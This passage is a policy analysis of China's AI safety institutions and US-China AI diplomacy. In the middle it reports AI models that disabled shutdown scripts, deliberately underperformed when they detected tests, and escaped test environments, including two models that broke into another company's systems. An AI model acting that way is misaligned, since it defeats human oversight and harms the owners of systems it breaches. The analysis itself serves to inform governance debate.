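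Lee also conceded that China has a smaller community concerned with frontier risk. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines", and academics who have joined international safety initiatives. The science ministry has helped issue trial rules on ethics review. Lee judged that this community has far less authority than the security and industrial agencies, and that a Chinese developer usually worries more about politically sensitive output than about any future capability threshold. Lee also questioned who would hold the "human control" of AI that Xi calls for.

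That question is awkward for Sheehan, who had treated the phrase as a sign that worries about frontier AI were reaching the leadership. At least one set of official documents answers it fairly directly. According to The Straits Times, the first CAC-backed framework, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A concern with Party rule or censorship would not explain that passage.

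### Which concern has the stronger institutions

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the CAC's guidance. It goes further than earlier versions, warning that AI is beginning to improve itself and that people may fail to foresee or control where this leads. It describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also calls for research into shared norms for catastrophic risk.

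Older priorities remain in the text. It calls innovation the "first priority" and lists unlawful output as one result of bad training data and of attacks on a model's safeguards. It also classifies foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk to AI *anquan*, which shows how broad the term is.

| Document | Who produced it | English used for *anquan* | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
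| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Party leadership | Safety | One clause on AI, near disasters and biosecurity | Sets a direction for officials |
| Company pledge, December 2024, revised July 2025 | Industry alliance guided by the industry ministry | Safety and security | Red-teaming, openness, data security; frontier risk added in 2025 | Voluntary |
| Generative AI standard, April 2025 | National standards authorities, within the CAC's system | Security | 31 risks, with political content first | Formally recommended; companies need to meet it to file a model |
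| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Cybersecurity standards committee, guided by the CAC | Safety | Loss of control, agents, cyberattacks, data, supply chains | Guidance |

The English wording suggests that Chinese drafters notice the difference between "safety" and "security". A translator's note in CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* records that the drafters chose "security" for the draft standard's English title, although CSET mostly preferred "safety". This is only a hint, because officials may also pick the word that foreign readers will like.

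China's institutions for controlling content are much stronger than those for managing frontier risk. Companies need the CAC's approval before launch, face its tests afterwards and risk penalties. Frontier risk has the leadership's attention but few institutions to deal with it. In July 2026 Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements chosen to show that Beijing is willing to cooperate. Two months later Framework 3.0 used almost the same sequence of phrases. This shows that officials took up Xi's line, but Chinese officials repeat a leader's words whether or not they have a plan to carry them out.

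The system the plenum called for is still being built. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* notes that the economic planning ministry's 2026 report urged "accelerating the construction" of a framework for preventing and controlling AI safety risks. After the release of Framework 3.0, a CAC official, Wang Zhiwei, admitted that regular professional testing still had to be built up, both of models' guardrails and for poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. China National Radio's website (央广网) reported the remark in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

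The CAC also has its own reasons for writing about frontier risk. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the agency to keep its influence over AI policy. That motive would explain why the agency covers a fashionable subject without much enforcement. It would also give the CAC, the country's most active AI regulator, a stake in the subject.

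Some of this could gain more force. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, The Straits Times reports. In an interview reprinted by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng told state television that regulators can use Framework 3.0 to assess companies even though it is not binding. The CAC already has a filing system and routine testing, so it could add questions about pathogens without creating a new agency. But finding out whether a model is hiding its abilities is much harder than checking its answers about Taiwan, and a bank of 2,000 questions is poorly suited to it.

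## Does Beijing act on its stated concerns, and are talks worth having?

Sheehan and the hawks both think Beijing cares at least as much about catching up with the United States as about frontier AI risk, and they oppose trading American chip exports for promises about safety. They disagree about whether talks can achieve much under those conditions.

### Reasons to doubt Beijing

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), published in Foreign Affairs, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted that the worst nuclear disaster of the Cold War happened at an obscure power station, Chernobyl, where poor safety measures and "authoritarian crisis bungling" caused the damage. They feared that China would repeat the pattern with AI.

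They gave their reasons in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley described a loose safety culture and a habit of suppressing the memory of disasters, so that nobody learns from them. Chinese authorities had harassed or detained people who raised the alarm about HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and later Covid. About 80 per cent of Chinese people were more hopeful than worried about AI, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Kelley also wondered whether China's support for international standards was "all for show".

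This argument doesn't depend on Xi being insincere. A leader who fears an AI disaster still needs reports of near misses from engineers, who have reason to keep quiet. Sheehan's research on what Chinese elites say about risk does not address that problem.

However, the examples come from medicine and public health, and Drexel and Kelley chose them because they went badly. In the best-known AI accident of summer 2026, two models from OpenAI, an American company, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed it. If no Chinese company has reported a similar accident, the reason may be that Chinese models are less capable, or that a company hid one, as Drexel and Kelley would predict.

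They were not answering Sheehan. Their article came out more than a year before his article on frontier risk, and in the interview Drexel recommended Sheehan's report on Chinese regulation.

Just before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire argued in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. McGuire had led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. His main evidence was the May 2024 meeting in Geneva, which Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described two years later as still the only official one. According to McGuire, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

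McGuire still favoured talks, provided they covered only safety. He wanted to combine them with "maximum pressure", which meant closing loopholes in chip controls to extend the American lead from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thought Beijing might then fear American AI enough to accept limits on both countries, and that it would keep its word because better American models would help Washington catch cheating. He did not explain how the models would help, and he considered any agreement reached under current conditions impossible to verify.

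He also compared AI with arms control. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after the crisis, their governments signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. He wrote that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

McGuire wrote that Beijing had "long sought" a dialogue on AI, but another former Biden official, Julian Gewirtz, remembers the Americans having to push for one. Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the same council, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave them "the cold shoulder" and agreed when it saw little downside. That reluctance is hard to explain if Beijing expected the talks to bring it technology. But Gewirtz also recalled Chinese unhappiness about export controls, which supports McGuire's account of what the diplomats wanted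 to discuss.

Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously yet. In *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a podcast episode from summer 2026, he told Sebastian Mallaby that Beijing's policy from 2018 to 2025 was roughly "benign neglect", apart from political censorship. He saw a little more attention in 2026, including a Politburo study session on artificial general intelligence. He expected Beijing to change course suddenly if a Chinese model did something frightening, much as it had moved from denying Covid to imposing lockdowns. He guessed that better safety techniques had a 30 per cent chance of preventing such incidents.

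Schneider advised waiting, because negotiation is easier once both governments believe in the problem. McGuire had rejected waiting for a crisis as a gamble on "a disaster terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus".

Neither McGuire's article nor Schneider's interview with Mallaby mentions Sheehan. Schneider and Gewirtz did challenge him in person, in the ChinaTalk conversation of May 2026. Sheehan had offered a "half-baked take" that China worries less than the United States about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because it does not feel besieged by foreign terrorists. Both men called this "a bad take", and Gewirtz said the Party plans for the worst case more than any other regime he could think of. Sheehan replied that the Party's paranoia is mostly about the United States and much less about non-state groups. His answer was direct and reasonable, but it also supports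 McGuire's argument, because a government that fears Washington more than terrorists has less reason to work with Washington against them.

### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan set out his own plan in July 2026 in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. The paper discusses many of the same issues as McGuire, but it names no critic, so it is not a direct reply.

Under the plan, each government reduces the risks of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The most important decisions therefore happen inside each country. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough.

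The two countries would then exchange limited information about new threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering pathogens or evading human control. Officials would handle the sensitive parts, and Track II dialogues would cover the rest. Sheehan thinks the Americans could also learn something from China's system for registering and testing models.

He had explained in the ChinaTalk conversation why he thinks Chinese testing needs help. Chinese laboratories already have to satisfy many government requirements, so they do little voluntary testing for frontier risks. American laboratories have historically faced few requirements and put more effort into voluntary tests.

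Talks can be useful without trust, and the Americans should not simply believe Chinese officials who say they are testing for a risk. Sheehan argues that detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a problem. Americans can combine that with an analysis of China's interests to predict what it will do. Contact should also keep each government from assuming the worst about the other.

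Sheehan thinks Washington should not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, because a government that adopts such measures only as a concession will carry them out badly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want, he thinks "we should walk away".

Safety knowledge can be awkward to share because it can also make a model more capable. For instance, researchers testing whether a model can design a pathogen have to work out what success looks like, and a developer could use the same test to train the model to do it. Sheehan suggests comparing the two effects. He writes that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. Americans would benefit from the extra safety because an accident with a Chinese model could harm people in other countries.

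The numbers are hypothetical, and there is no agreed unit for either quantity. Still, McGuire's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead the Americans would lose by sharing. He says models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a 2 percent gain equals about three and a half days of progress, which is very little against an eight-month lead. Ten such techniques would equal about five weeks. The loss depends on how many techniques the Americans share and whether they can estimate the side effects beforehand, since a technique they misjudged could reduce the lead by far more.

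### Which objections remain

The plan deals well with McGuire's worry about verification because it contains no promise that China could break. It also meets his demand that talks exclude export controls, so on these points the two men want nearly the same kind of meeting.

Technical exchanges still carry a risk of leakage. If they looked too risky, Sheehan would move to more general discussion, but that is less likely to improve anyone's tests. In Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said Chinese laboratories think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. That gives Americans a reason to share good methods, since Chinese companies might use them, but it also suggests that sharing could let those companies keep their own safety spending low.

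Beijing could also use the talks to gain time. It would gain little if the talks leave export controls alone, but American officials might delay new controls to protect the diplomatic mood. Sheehan rules out trading away the controls, but he doesn't say how many unproductive meetings should pass before the Americans walk away. He also concedes that knowledgeable officials may still do nothing.

McGuire and Sheehan disagree more deeply about how pressure would affect Beijing. McGuire expects a wider American lead to frighten it into restraint. Sheehan had said in April that countries behind in a technology worry less about dangers that others will face first. If he is right, a wider lead could weaken China's reasons to test its models. Both could happen, because a government can fear a rival's AI while neglecting the risks of its own.

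In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Singer (2026) criticised people who think progress is possible only when China is desperate, a view close to McGuire's. He also criticised those who want full treaties before the two countries agree on the most serious risks. Sheehan told Thompson he doubted that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage", disputing US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's claim that losing the AI race would mean losing everything. If Sheehan is right, a small leak of capability matters less.

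### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 the argument about sincerity turned to pacing, the proposal to deliberately slow the most advanced AI. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for pacing, tighter chip controls on China, and a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script".

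In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) disagreed with some observers who concluded that Beijing had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. They argued that China's wider technology and policy community was sceptical of pacing but had not rejected it. Many of the sceptics questioned Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown was feasible.

It is unclear whom they were answering, because they attributed the opposing view only to "some", with a link to a post on Sheehan's own X account. Lee's September article did not take that view. It reported the official attacks on Amodei but said that Chinese officials, researchers and companies were debating the pace of development in their own terms.

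Sheehan and Zhuang's best public evidence is that the Chinese government did not react to the idea of slowing down until Amodei attached it to an attack on the Party and a plan to hold back Chinese companies. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 AI company employees had already said that safety might require slowing down. Chinese media covered this, but the government made no official statement. The contrast suggests that the attack caused much of the anger. But Amodei's essay was also more prominent, and the government's silence in the summer did not mean that it agreed.

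State media were inconsistent. In the Global Times, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) quoted an expert who called cooperation the only path forward. Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts saw both sides of the American debate as trying to contain China. Calls for cooperation don't commit Beijing to anything, so they are weak evidence that it would accept any limits.

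Sheehan and Zhuang also rely on private conversations in which, they say, some influential members of China's AI policy community expressed growing concern about frontier risks and an interest in pacing. Readers cannot check who these people are, how many spoke or how much influence they have. Their anonymity is understandable, since the foreign ministry had just attacked the idea. People may say things in private that they would not publish, but they may also tell a visiting American what he hopes to hear.

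Later public evidence is mixed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a November article in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Qiushi article did not call for a slowdown, and it may not signal any change of policy.

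On December 2, Wen Gao told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao opposed restrictions that would hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". His remarks are awkward for Sheehan, who had presented Gao's 2021 paper as an early sign that influential Chinese scientists feared catastrophe. On pacing, at least, Gao has moved from scepticism to rejection. He did say that regulation should make AI systems trustworthy, which is compatible with Sheehan's plan for safety in parallel because that plan does not require anyone to slow down.

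Pacing is therefore a poor test of whether Beijing is sincere about safety. Trump opposed it too, and Lee reports that he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Even Thorbecke, who had argued for talks with China, called the slogan "incredibly hollow" in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

### What Chinese companies do

Company behaviour is a better test than reactions to an American essay. Thorbecke cited Concordia's figure of a 60 per cent rise in safety papers, which suggests growing scientific interest but may partly reflect growth in AI research as a whole. Thorbecke also cited Concordia's finding that five of ten leading developers had published any safety results, but a company could be counted among the five for a single set of results that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

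The record on promises is worse. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from 2025, found that no Chinese company that signed the international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek signed the domestic pledge of December 2024 but was missing from the second round in July 2025. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests for frontier risks internally without publishing the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its testing is careful or minimal, and Sheehan wants talks to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

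China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website when AI Frontiers assessed it. It mainly represented China abroad. Its best technical work came from a member institution, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia to test Chinese and foreign models against its framework for frontier risks, using evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute. This is a small example of safety methods spreading between countries without a treaty, as Sheehan proposes, though it involved a state-backed laboratory rather than a company under commercial pressure.

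### The official dialogue

The governments have gone further than Sheehan expected in May, when he had very low hopes for a grand bargain or a working hotline. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither side agreed to slow AI development. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026".

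The word "next" probably refers back to September, when the two teams discussed AI during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. On November 11 Bessent said he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026). Sheehan, among others, had proposed something close to this exchange of testing standards.

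Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and that Washington had tightened chip restrictions just beforehand. If Washington did tighten them, the prospect of talks did not stop new controls, which counts against the fear that Beijing can use dialogue to delay them. Bessent said the leaders also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. The Chinese record of the meeting is short and, as jacquesthibs notes, adds little detail.

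Sessions of the new dialogue are separate from leaders' meetings. On November 24, a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on the Chinese news site Caixin, still described the next session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced one by early December. It is also unclear whether the incident channel is working. Drexel and Kelley's objection applies especially to this channel, because Chinese officials can warn Washington about an accident only if a laboratory has reported it to them.
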